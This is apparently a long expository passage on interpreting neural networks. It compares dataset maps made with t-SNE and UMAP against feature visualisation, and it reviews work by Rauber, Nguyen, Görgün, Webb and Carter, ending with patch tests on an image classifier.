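"Visualizing Data using t-SNE" reports a test of how well a two-dimensional map of 6,000 handwritten digits preserves neighbours. Giving each digit the label of its nearest neighbour produced an error rate of 5.75% with all 784 pixel values and 5.13% with only the two map coordinates. The comparison may favour the map, because this version of t-SNE used all 60,000 digits in the collection to calculate the similarities, but it is still impressive that two numbers per image preserved so much. The map also put "continental"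 sevens, which have a bar through the stem, in a small group of their own, although they have the same label as other sevens.

These maps compared pixels. For data with a more complicated structure, van der Maaten and Hinton suggested applying t-SNE to the output of a multi-layer network. *Visualizing Representations*, a post on this technique, argues that higher-level representations tend to be "simpler and calmer" than raw data, so mapping them can help people understand the data as well as the network.

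### How UMAP differs

The original t-SNE compares every pair of inputs, which makes it impractical for many more than 10,000 of them. van der Maaten (2014), in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, developed a faster approximation, known as Barnes-Hut t-SNE, that can handle millions. UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection, saves time by linking each input only to its k nearest neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, define the weight of the link from i to j as

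w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d is the distance between the two vectors and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has weight 1. The program chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. With k = 3, the brown cow's links have weights of 1 to the white cow, 0.41 to the empty meadow and 0.17 to the cow on the beach, and it has no link to the empty beach. If the links between two inputs have weights a and b in the two directions, UMAP combines them into a + b − ab.

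UMAP places the points by pulling linked inputs together and pushing each input away from a random sample of others. Unlike t-SNE, it does not divide the similarities by a total over all pairs, which is another reason it is fast. Its loss function also directly penalises placing unlinked inputs close together, whereas t-SNE's does so only indirectly.

McInnes and colleagues claim that UMAP is faster and "arguably" preserves more of the large-scale arrangement of the data. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) makes the same comparison without the "arguably". The user still has to choose k. A small k preserves fine detail but can turn random variation into apparent groups, while a large k shows the overall structure better but averages out the detail. A separate setting, which McInnes and colleagues consider essentially aesthetic, controls how tightly points can pack together.

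### Karpathy's map of ImageNet

In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (2014), Karpathy arranged 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how a convolutional network represented them. He recorded each photograph's activations on the 4,096 units of a late fully connected layer, then used Barnes-Hut t-SNE to place the photographs on a flat map. One version shows them exactly where the algorithm put them, and another fills every position of a square grid with the nearest photograph. The grid makes the pictures easier to see but stretches the corners, because the original map is roughly circular.

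Karpathy pointed out that 4,096 dimensions cannot fit precisely into two, so he drew an edge between each pair of neighbouring photographs in the grid. The edge is bright red if their full activation vectors are far apart and black if they are close. A viewer can then tell whether the network represents two adjacent photographs similarly or they merely ended up side by side.

The map gives an overview of a whole dataset that nobody could get by looking at 4,096 units one at a time. Karpathy published it with the code and data, but included no experiment on what the network does with the similarities.

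### Handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) argued in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers had mostly used such maps as illustrations, and tried to learn from them. They trained a fully connected network, with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and a convolutional network on each of three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). They then used t-SNE to map the activation vectors of 2,000 images at a time.

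To measure how well a map separates the classes, they calculated its neighbourhood hit. This is the share of each point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to the same class, averaged over all points. The results below are for images that the networks had not seen in training:

| Images | What the map arranges | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Raw pixels | 89.1% |
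| Handwritten digits | Last hidden layer, fully connected network, before training | 83.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Last hidden layer, fully connected network, after training | 98.4% |
| House numbers | Last hidden layer, fully connected network, before training | 20.9% |
| House numbers | First hidden layer, fully connected network, after training | 52.8% |
| House numbers | Last hidden layer, fully connected network, after training | 67.0% |
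| House numbers | Last hidden layer, convolutional network, after training | 85.0% |
| Object photographs | Last hidden layer, convolutional network, after training | 53.4% |

Rauber and colleagues were surprised to find that a fully connected network with random weights already separates handwritten digits almost as well as the raw pixels do. Neat groups on a map are therefore not enough to show that a network has learned anything, so a map of the same network before training is a useful comparison. For house numbers, most of the separation appeared only with training.

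The table also shows where in a network the classes become separated. On house numbers, the fully connected network separated them noticeably better in its last hidden layer than in its first. On handwritten digits, the groups were already clear after one layer, and the later layers mostly tightened them. Rauber and colleagues started each layer's map from the same initial layout so they could follow the images from layer to layer. Otherwise, t-SNE can rearrange whole groups after a small change in the data. Webb and colleagues later mapped blood cells through every layer of their network.

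In the map of the object photographs, only 53.4% of neighbours shared a class, yet the network labelled 78.7% of the same images correctly. Rauber and colleagues conclude that clear separation implies an easy task, but that the task may not be difficult when separation is poor.

Rauber and colleagues found that every digit in the house-number maps formed two groups. When they looked at the images, they saw that one group contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other light digits on dark backgrounds. Nobody had labelled the images this way, and the researchers knew of no earlier report of the pattern, though hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

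They reasoned that the networks would do better without this difference to deal with. So they processed the images to keep only the edges, which look much the same for light and dark digits, and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 points for the convolutional one, and the double groups disappeared.

This is good evidence that they interpreted the groups correctly. It is weaker evidence about what the original networks relied on, because the processing also removed colour and slightly blurred the images, and the improved results came from newly trained networks. One could test the original networks by reversing light and dark in a picture and checking whether the predicted digit changes.

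### Mislabelled and confused images

A single point in the wrong place can be as informative as a whole group. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the 2,000 house-number training images on one map, and one of those two had the wrong label. The map helped reveal this, but a researcher could have found it from a list of errors alone.

The map was more helpful in explaining why the network mislabelled a test image of a 9. The network had placed the image near dark 2s on light backgrounds, and the dark border to the right of the 9 could be mistaken for part of a badly formed 2. Someone who knew only about the error might not have thought of the border.

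A map can also raise doubts about a correct answer. Two training images of a 7 lay among the 1s, which they resembled. The network labelled both correctly, so a list of its errors would not include them. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the last step of the network may have learned to make exceptions for these images, in which case it could fail on similar new ones. They also advise care with such small sets of points, because t-SNE may place them elsewhere when it starts from different positions.

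For the object photographs, most errors lay near the centre of the map, in a region where several classes overlapped, which Rauber and colleagues call a confusion zone. Elsewhere on the map, a car that looked very much like a truck lay in the middle of the trucks. Such cases show a researcher which pairs of classes to investigate and which images to start with.

### Mapping the units as well

Rauber and colleagues also made maps in which each point is a unit, which is a column of the activation table rather than a row. The distance between units i and j is 1 − |rᵢⱼ|, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between their responses over a set of images. They placed the units using multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances, because they found that it arranged related units more coherently than t-SNE.

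Because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation, two units that respond to opposite things can count as nearly identical. In the cow classifier, the grass and sand units have a correlation of −0.99 over the five photographs, so their distance is 0.01 and they would sit almost on top of each other on a map of units. This makes some sense, because either unit gives nearly as much information about the scenery as the other, but it doesn't mean that both respond to the same thing.

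In the convolutional network for handwritten digits, the units that best distinguished 8s from other digits were scattered across the map before training and close together afterwards. The same happened for every other digit. Rauber and colleagues take this to show that training creates sets of related units that work together. However, they identified the units with a separate statistical model that learned to recognise digits from the activations. That model measured how useful a unit's response could be for recognising an 8, not how much the network used that response.

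They consider the maps of inputs and the maps of units complementary, and used both to study unit 460 in the house-number network. The map of units associated it with the digit 3. When they coloured the map of inputs by how strongly each image activated the unit, only the group of 3s with light backgrounds stood out, while the other group of 3s did not. The unit also responded strongly to a 5 on a light background that, on closer inspection, looked rather like a 3. Neither map alone would have been enough to describe the unit this precisely.

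### Similar in what respect

An embedding shows that two inputs are alike to the network, but not in what respect. The two pasture cows are neighbours on the cow classifier's map, but they share both grass and muzzles, and the map doesn't show which of these brings them together. The squared distance of 113 between the brown cow and the cow on the beach is the sum of 64 from the grass unit, 49 from the sand unit and 0 from the muzzle unit. Someone who had these figures and knew what each unit responds to could work out that only the scenery separates the two cows, but the map shows only the combined distance.

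People usually interpret a group of real images by looking at it and guessing what its members share. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped a collection of faces with ten photographs of each person, and some people's photographs split into two groups. The groups sometimes differed in the direction the head faced, and sometimes in expression or whether the person wore glasses. The positions of the points are consistent with any of these explanations. In the house numbers, the difference between light and dark digits was easy to notice, but a group might also share a texture or a camera artefact that a person would overlook.

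A map can contain only activations that occur in the sampled data, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes. If a researcher had no photographs of cows on beaches, the map could not show that the cow classifier places them far from other cows. Even with a million photographs, a viewer of a map like Karpathy's would have to infer from the pictures which features the network responds to.

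## Why each method misses what the other shows

A map of the dataset does not show what the inputs in a group have in common, and the input that most activates a unit does not show which real inputs the network treats as similar. Better pictures or more data would not solve either problem. Both methods summarise the same table of activations, but simple algebra shows that either summary can change while the other stays exactly the same.

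### Rotating the units

Let A be this table, and let aᵢ be its row for input i. Multiply A by a square matrix R for which RRᵀ = I. Such a matrix rotates activation space, or reflects it, without stretching it. The new table AR has as many columns as the old one, but each new unit is a weighted sum of the old units. The squared distance between two inputs becomes

‖aᵢR − aⱼR‖² = (aᵢ − aⱼ)RRᵀ(aᵢ − aⱼ)ᵀ = ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖²

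so every distance stays the same. In their usual form, t-SNE and UMAP use only these distances, so they produce the same map if they start from the same layout.

Take four invented images and a layer with two units. Unit 1 responds to stripes and unit 2 to red. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 and (unit 2 − unit 1)/√2:

| Image | Units 1 and 2 before | Units 1 and 2 after |
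|---|---|---|
| a, striped and grey | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| b, plain and red | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| c, striped and red | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |
| d, plain and grey | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The images form a square both before and after the rotation. Image a is 2 away from c and d, and 2.83 away from b. But the rotation changes each unit's top examples. Before it, a and c excite unit 1 equally and b has no effect on it. Afterwards, c is the only top example, and a and b excite the unit equally. Unit 2 used to respond equally to both red images, but now it responds most to b, and stripes suppress it. Visualising the units would probably produce a picture of stripes and a picture of red before the rotation, and pictures of red stripes and plain red after it.

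The next layer can cancel the rotation. If the network computes its output by applying weights w to the row a, and nothing else happens between the two layers, then applying Rᵀw to the row aR gives the same output for every possible image. The original and rotated networks therefore rely on the same features of the input, although their units have different preferred inputs.

The same thing happens with a real network. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, applied a random rotation to the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the original filters clearly detect edges, but the rotated ones show hardly any trace of edge detectors. The rotation also changes the units' preferred inputs, since a first-layer unit's preferred input matches its filter. Several standard measures of representational similarity would treat the two versions as equivalent.

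The argument depends on using straight-line distance. If a researcher instead added up the differences unit by unit, images a and b would be 4 apart before the rotation and 2.83 apart after it.

### The same top examples with different groups

The converse needs two networks, each with two units, and four new images:

| Image | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| a, lemon | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
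| b, tennis racket | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| c, tennis ball | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| d, frying pan | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

The lemon is unit 1's top example in both networks, and the racket is unit 2's. But in the first network the tennis ball is 1 away from the lemon and 3.6 away from the racket, while in the second these distances are swapped. The first network groups things that look alike, such as the round yellow ball with the lemon and the pan with the racket, while the second groups things that people use together. If the synthesised images also showed a lemon for unit 1 and a racket for unit 2 in both networks, they would not reveal this difference.

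A unit's top example depends only on the highest entry in its column, whereas distances depend on every entry. Someone with the complete columns could calculate all the distances, but the preferred inputs don't show how the units respond to other inputs.

Preferred inputs and the groups therefore do not determine each other, so a researcher who has one can learn something new from the other.

Exact distances leave out surprisingly little. They don't determine the table's rotation, which takes m(m − 1)/2 numbers to specify for m units, or 32,640 for a layer of 256 units. A table of that layer's responses to a million images has 256 million entries. Exact distances therefore determine almost everything about the table except what each unit responds to. A flat map preserves much less, which is why Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) object to such maps in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions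 in deep networks*.

### What tuning and geometry determine

Kriegeskorte and Wei give the fullest account of this relation, for neurons in the brain. They use "tuning" to mean how a neuron's response varies with the stimulus, and "geometry" to mean the arrangement of a population's response patterns.

They show that the geometry determines how much an observer could learn from the population. It determines the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observer could detect a small change in the stimulus, and the mutual information, which measures how much a response reveals on average about the stimulus that caused it. It also determines how well an ideal observer, one who uses the responses as well as possible, would do in a range of perceptual tasks.

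These results are about noisy responses. In the simplest case, each unit has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal observer guessing which of two equally likely images caused a response will be wrong with probability Φ(−d/2), where d is the distance between the images and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the striped and red images, the observer will be wrong 16% of the time when telling a from c and 8% of the time when telling a from b. This noise is equally strong in every direction, so rotating the units changes neither the noise nor the distances, and the error rates stay the same.

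However, an ideal observer can combine all the units in any way, while a unit in the next layer might receive input only from unit 1. Before the rotation, that unit can detect stripes. Afterwards it receives 1.41 for both the striped grey image and the plain red one, so it cannot distinguish them. The information is still in the layer, but this unit no longer receives it. Tuning therefore matters for understanding how a network uses the information, and Kriegeskorte and Wei recommend studying tuning and geometry together.

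### Whether a trained network could be rotated

The rotated table contains a negative activation, −1.41, and many networks replace negative activations with zero. This restricts which rotations are possible. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) prove that if a population's responses are all non-negative and differ enough from unit to unit, the only rotations or reflections that keep them non-negative are those that reorder the units, which leaves each unit's tuning unchanged.

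The striped image (a) lies on the axis of unit 1 and the red image (b) on the axis of unit 2, so turning the axes by even one degree makes one of their activations negative. With some other data, the axes can turn further before any activation becomes negative. For example, a rotation can change the activations of two images from (2, 1) and (1, 2) to (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34).

The theorem does not fully apply to maps, because it assumes that the dot products between activation vectors stay fixed. A map based on distances does not require this, since adding a constant to a unit's responses can change the dot products but not the distances. If we add 1.41 to the second unit after the 45-degree rotation, the four images become (1.41, 0), (1.41, 2.83), (2.83, 1.41) and (0, 1.41). All the activations are now non-negative, and the images still form the same square, so the map looks the same.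 But the sum of the squared activations has risen from 16 to 24, so a network trained to keep its activity low would tend to avoid this arrangement.

Trained networks seem to favour some axes over others. Khosla and Williams found that the units of separately trained image classifiers matched better before rotation than after. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that single units must match in sufficiently minimal networks with similar representations of a hard task, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes language models as an intermediate case. These results make an arbitrary rotation less plausible in practice, but a researcher who has only a map still cannot identify the axes from it.

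It may also be possible to predict a neuron's tuning from relations that do not strictly determine it. In *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, Lässig (2026) trained a decoder to estimate which edge orientation each neuron in a mouse's visual cortex preferred, using only how strongly the responses of 512 neurons correlated with one another. Its average error on new neurons was 25 degrees, compared with 41 degrees for the best constant guess. It did well for neurons that preferred horizontal or vertical edges, but little better than chance for those that preferred diagonal ones. These correlations compare neurons, whereas a dataset embedding compares inputs, so the result does not show that tuning could be predicted from an embedding. Training the decoder also required thousands of neurons with known preferences.

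### Other differences between the methods

Feature visualisation by optimisation can find patterns that no image in the dataset contains, which helps predict how a network might behave in unfamiliar conditions. A map made by embedding a dataset depends on which inputs are sampled. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* advises sampling from the kind of data of interest to the researcher, and using a sample large enough to cover what the network represents. Its examples generally use a million activation vectors, though 100,000 were often sufficient.

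A preferred input shows what excites a unit most, but the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues studied usually responded only weakly. A map gives each image one point, however strongly the image excites any unit, so the map represents ordinary inputs better. But it can easily hide rare ones. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a particular kind of object, a map of 50,000 photographs will have about five points for it, while a unit that detects the object would still have a clear preferred input.

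Dey and colleagues consider the preferred inputs of single units "not sufficient, and sometimes misleading", partly because units rarely respond alone. A map is based on the combinations that occur. Yet *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* concedes that this kind of map loses the structure of those combinations, so it offers little help in thinking about new ones. In the example with stripes and red, a map would place the striped red image at equal distances from the striped grey one and the plain red one. Only someone who knew the units' preferences could explain that position as stripes plus red and predict where an image with stronger stripes would go.

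The two methods go wrong for different reasons. Feature visualisation depends on how the optimiser represents the image. For example, Dey and colleagues got noise when they adjusted the pixels directly. A map depends on the algorithm that reduces the activation vectors to a few dimensions, and on its settings.

Dey and colleagues tested several such algorithms on 28 edge-detecting filters, which they built to differ in three properties: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether they go from dark to light or light to dark. They recorded the filters' responses to photographs, reduced these to three or six dimensions with each algorithm, and synthesised images for points along each dimension to see what changed. Independent component analysis, which looks for dimensions that vary independently of one another, recovered all three properties. PCA missed the angle, and the two other algorithms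 recovered none. The experiment did not include t-SNE or UMAP, and the researchers judged the images themselves while knowing which properties they hoped to find, a risk they acknowledge. Still, it shows that a summary of the activations can omit a property that is present in them.

The two methods have different sources of error, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two visualisations from the same optimiser. If a unit's synthesised image shows stripes and the unit also responds strongly throughout a group of striped photographs, the stripes are unlikely to be an artefact of the optimiser or the layout.

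### Blind spots that both methods share

Two methods can complement each other and still leave out something important. For example, rotating the activations of the two images from (2, 1) and (1, 2) to (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34) preserves the distance between them and each unit's top example. But unit 2, which responded to both images before the rotation, now responds only to the second. A researcher who compared the distances and the top examples would find no difference between the two networks.

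Even the complete table does not show how later layers use what it records. For the two cow classifiers, both methods would correctly show that the layer represents sand, although neither classifier uses the sand unit. Dorrell and colleagues make the related point that adding units with no connection to the output changes the similarities between activation vectors without changing what the network does. They note that a network trained with a penalty on activity would keep such units nearly inactive. That would reduce the problem, but a researcher still cannot assume that every active unit matters for the output under study.

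The methods can also share a source of error. Suppose most meadows in a collection of photographs have fences, and a unit responds only to grass. A group of meadow photographs on the map will contain many fences, and a generator trained on the same collection may add a fence to the unit's synthesised image. The map and the image would then both suggest that fences matter to the unit. Researchers could expose the mistake by repeating the visualisation without the generator, or by removing the fences from some photographs and measuring the unit's response again.

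## How the two methods have been combined

Researchers have combined feature visualisation and dataset embedding in two ways. Some group real inputs and use the groups to decide which images to synthesise for a unit. Others map many inputs and synthesise an image for each region of the map, to show what the inputs there have in common. In both cases the synthesised images depend on the dataset, so their agreement with the map is weaker evidence than if researchers had produced the two separately.

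### A separate image for each kind of input

ImageNet photographs with the label "grocery store" show rows of fruit, cashiers at work, and shopfronts seen from the car park. A classifier's output unit for this label has to respond to all of them. An ordinary search for the unit's preferred input may draw apples in one part of the image and a piece of shopfront in another, because both raise the activation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, synthesised one image for each kind of photograph instead:

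1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training photographs with the label through the classifier, and record their activation vectors in a late layer of 4,096 units.
2. Reduce each vector to 50 numbers with PCA, then use t-SNE to place the photographs on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into ten groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
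4. For each group, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Start the usual search from this blurred average instead of from random pixels.

For the grocery store unit, the searches produced rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and the outside of a shop. The network's top labels for two of the images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Some of the training photographs labelled "grocery store" are just as ambiguous, showing rows of apples or artichokes.

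Nguyen and colleagues found that the search often kept the colours and general layout of the photographs it started from but redrew the objects at a different size or in a different number. Sometimes it replaced the starting image entirely. For one hidden unit, searches that began with a white photocopier and a truck both ended with a yellow dog. If the search had only sharpened the photographs, the images would have reflected the dataset and revealed little about the unit.

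Searches for images that activate the "bell pepper" unit produced whole peppers when they started from stuffed or sliced ones. The network may never have learned to connect the stuffing with the label. But whole peppers may also be much more common in the training set, and that alone could bias the search towards them.

The unit for fishing reels is a more suggestive case. Some photographs with that label show a caught fish lying on grass, and a search that started from one of these added more fish and no reels. If the network treats fish as evidence for a reel, erasing the fish from such photographs should lower the unit's score.

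Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to hidden units, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that excited each unit most. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety in what they responded to, but the variety increased in later layers. One image for a unit in the sixth layer looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver. The unit's top 15 examples included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so perhaps it responds to anything underwater, or perhaps the grouping was too coarse to separate the animals from the divers. Two further methods, which trace a unit's activation back to the pixels, did not show which explanation was right.

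The user has to choose the number of groups. If the user chooses ten, k-means will return ten groups even for a unit that responds to only one kind of input, so ten images are no evidence that the unit distinguishes ten kinds of input.

### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) depends much more heavily on the dataset. It adjusts a random image until the image's activations in several layers of the network have the same distribution as those of 50 reference images, instead of maximising a unit's activation. For an output unit, the references are random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

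For example, a channel might respond at four positions in an image. Its responses to one reference picture, sorted by size, are 0, 0, 1 and 5, and its responses to another are 0, 0, 3 and 7. The averages of the sorted lists are 0, 0, 2 and 6. An image that repeats the channel's preferred pattern everywhere might produce 6, 6, 6 and 6. A search for the highest total activation would favour this image, but its mean squared difference from the averages is (36 + 36 + 16 + 0)/4 = 22. An image that shows the pattern once, with a faint trace of it elsewhere, can reduce the difference to zero.

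This explains why the method avoids the repeated fragments that clutter many other visualisations. The drawback is that sorting discards positions, so the channel's score would be the same whether the faint trace was next to the pattern or in the opposite corner. Görgün and colleagues report that their images lose local detail and can have an unrealistic structure, as with a Persian cat, and that complicated scenes such as an ambulance remain difficult.

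They compared their images for ImageNet classes with those of three other methods. One is optimisation in the Fourier basis. Another, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave and adjusts only its phase. The third, DeepInversion, also makes use of the statistics of a network's activations. The network under study was ResNet50, an image classifier, and they used CLIP to judge whether the images made sense to a different model:

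| Images | Labelled correctly by ResNet50 | Labelled correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier basis | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images almost as often as real photographs. VITAL did best on all three tasks in a study with 58 participants, who rated how well images matched a word, rated how well they matched a set of reference pictures, and described some images in their own words. Its lead was smaller in a multiple-choice test with 42 participants, who answered correctly for hidden units 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier basis.

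An image is likely to be recognisable if its activations match those of photographs of the right thing, so these tests are less informative about the unit itself. If most pictures of birds' beaks also contain grass, matching their activations will put grass in the image, whether or not the unit responds to it. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore use an attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to estimate how much each activation contributed to the unit's response, and multiply the activation by that estimate. For a unit that detects ears, this helped keep irrelevant background out of the image, though the result can only be as accurate as the attribution.

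They also tested the effect of wrong reference pictures by adding 20 photographs from other classes. CLIP then recognised only 47% of the images, while ResNet50 still labelled 99.9% of them correctly. The choice of references can thus change an image a great deal without changing the network's label for it.

Another comparison measured how strongly the images excite hidden units. Across 90 units, a synthesised image excited its unit more strongly than a real image from the unit's top 50 examples about 56% of the time for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier basis and 26% for MACO. The Fourier basis and MACO both search for the strongest activation, but their images usually excited the unit less than the top real images did, perhaps because both methods restrict the search.

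For polysemantic units, Görgün and colleagues return to synthesising one image from each group, using k-means to group 1,000 patches. For one ResNet50 channel, the images showed a burrito and a dog's body, and for another, a submarine, a lotion and a bird. They show four such channels but do not measure how often the groups separate a unit's different functions correctly.

They also used a t-SNE map of five dog breeds to check the images themselves. The real photographs formed five separate groups. The Fourier-basis images for all five breeds fell in a single spot away from every photograph, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right groups. The Fourier-basis result is a warning that the network represents these supposedly ideal dogs differently from any real dog. VITAL's success is less surprising, because the method had already matched its images' activations to those of real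 dogs.

### Groups of white blood cells

Webb and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from maps to synthesised images, with their network for distinguishing two types of white blood cell, lymphocytes and neutrophils. People often find these hard to tell apart in such small images. The dataset contained 10,901 lymphocyte images and 17,424 neutrophil images, and the researchers kept 20% of the total for testing. One of the two colour channels mostly shows the nucleus and the other the cytoplasm around it.

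Before training the network, Webb and colleagues deleted every pixel fainter than 20% of its channel's maximum because they worried that the network would identify cell types from traces of the experimental set-up in the background. The trained network labelled 95% of the test images correctly, including 98% of the lymphocytes and 93% of the neutrophils. With gentler filtering, accuracy rose to about 97 or 98%, possibly because more of each cell remained, or because some of the unwanted background did.

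They then used UMAP to map the test images at each of the ten convolutional layers and the first two fully connected layers. Every map used the same random seed, which made groups easier to follow from layer to layer. One group of neutrophils already stood apart in the first layer, and Webb and colleagues suspect that a person could recognise these cells by eye. From the seventh layer on, the two types were well separated. The researchers suggest that some later layers may be redundant, and training a network without them could test this. As with the networks that Rauber and colleagues studied, a map from before training would be a useful comparison.

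To see what the units respond to, Webb and colleagues synthesised images for single channels, using the Fourier basis and random transformations but no learned prior. They could not easily tell which parts of an image showed the channel's pattern and which were artefacts, so they passed the image back through the network, recorded where the channel responded, and darkened the rest. If the darkened image produced nearly the same response, they could be fairly confident that they had kept the parts showing the pattern.

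The images for the first few layers showed plain colours and edges, and those for later layers showed textures and patterns, then shapes. Beyond the sixth convolutional layer the images became hard to read, and a few similar patterns dominated most of them. Webb and colleagues compare their network to one that separates cats from dogs. Its last layers should represent the difference between the two animals, and it's unclear what a picture of that difference would look like. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the optimisation may also be part of the cause. They note that images for deeper layers generally needed more optimisation steps, and that too many steps spoiled them.

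They brought the two methods together by synthesising an image for each group on a map. DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of points and does not need to know their number in advance, found the groups. For a group c, each channel i then gets the weight

wᵢ = ReLU((m_c,i − m_t,i) / σ_t,i)

Here m_c,i is the channel's median activation in the group, m_t,i is its median over all cells, and σ_t,i is its standard deviation over all cells. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Webb and colleagues divided the weights by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1, and used them to decide how strongly the search should try to excite each channel. With three channels and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

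| Channel | Median in the group | Median over all cells | Standard deviation | Difference in standard deviations | After ReLU | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The common factor is √(2² + 1²), about 2.24. The search therefore maximises 0.89 × channel 1 + 0.45 × channel 2.

Channel 2 is nearly as active in this group as channel 1, but it gets half the weight because it is also active in most other cells. The image therefore emphasises what distinguishes the group, and may omit something that all its members share with the rest of the dataset. Channel 3 is as unusual in this group as channel 1, but its activation is unusually low, so ReLU removes it. If a group of cells stood out because it lacked a structure that most cells have, its image would not show this.

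Webb and colleagues published such images for groups in the third and ninth convolutional layers. The ninth is one of the layers where the map separates the two types of cell well but the images for single channels are hard to read. Images for groups combine the same channels, so they do not solve this problem. The map shows that the late layers distinguish the cells, but the visualisations do not make clear which features they use to do so.

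Webb and colleagues also ran no causal test, such as ablating a channel or editing a cell to see whether the network's label changed, so their results do not show which patterns the network relies on. Their images would suit such a test well because the nucleus and the cytoplasm are mostly in separate colour channels. A researcher could combine the nucleus of a lymphocyte with the cytoplasm of a neutrophil and see which label the network assigns.

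### Activation atlases

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Shan Carter and colleagues mapped InceptionV1, a classifier with 1,000 labels, on a much larger scale. An activation atlas resembles Karpathy's map of ImageNet photographs, but shows synthesised images in place of the photographs. To make one, they went through five steps:

1. Pass one million training photographs through the network. From each, record the activation vector of one randomly chosen patch, avoiding the edges.
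2. Use UMAP to place the million vectors on a flat map.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average vector.
5. Estimate which labels the vectors in each cell support.

In the fourth step, the search looks for an image whose activation vector h points in the same direction as the average vector v. The usual objective for a direction is the dot product h · v, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It can be large even if h points somewhere else. If v is (1, 1), then (5, 5) and (10, 0) both have a dot product of 10 with it, although the second vector involves only one of the two units. Carter and colleagues therefore maximise

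(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With n = 2, the vector (5, 5) still scores 10, but (10, 0) scores only 5.

The fifth step is a form of attribution. For each unit, they multiply the activation by the rate at which a label's score would rise if the activation rose slightly, then add up the products. This is straightforward in the layer just before the scores, because the scores are weighted sums of the activations. In earlier layers the result is only an approximation and depends on the rest of the photograph, so they average it over all the vectors in a cell. In the earliest layers the averages are very small and the labels fairly arbitrary.

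The atlas of one middle layer has a region of animal heads, followed by fur, then legs and feet on different kinds of ground, and finally beaches and open water. People, text and fruit are on the other side. Some cells in the water region show no animals but support labels such as "starfish" and "sea lion". This suggests that InceptionV1 uses water as evidence for sea animals, much as the invented cow classifier uses grass as evidence for cows. A map of photographs would not have shown which labels the water supports.

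Atlases of several layers can also suggest how the network builds a label. In the middle layer with the animal heads and beaches, sand and water occupy separate cells, and both support "sandbar". In the last layer before the scores, a single cell shows sand and water together. In the layer just after the middle one, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the cranes and water presumably help the network tell fireboats from streetcars.

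### Testing an atlas with patches

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two labels. They kept only vectors that contributed strongly to one of the labels, arranged these from left to right by which label they contributed to more, and used t-SNE to place similar vectors at similar heights.

"Activation Atlas" compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", and one of the images on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. In the last layer, this pattern supported the label "baseball" more than any other. The researchers concluded that the network uses similar activations for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They tested this by pasting a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the network's first choice to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

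Other comparisons suggested similar patches. When "scuba diver" was compared with "snorkel", the scuba diver's side showed a round, shiny, metallic shape that mainly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues think the network uses this shape to recognise air tanks. Noodles seemed to distinguish a wok from a frying pan, though less strongly, and a patch of noodles had less effect on the frying pan's score.

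They then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the label they wanted to change. The network switched to the intended label in about two-fifths of cases, or about half when they chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it did not work merely by covering evidence for the original label.

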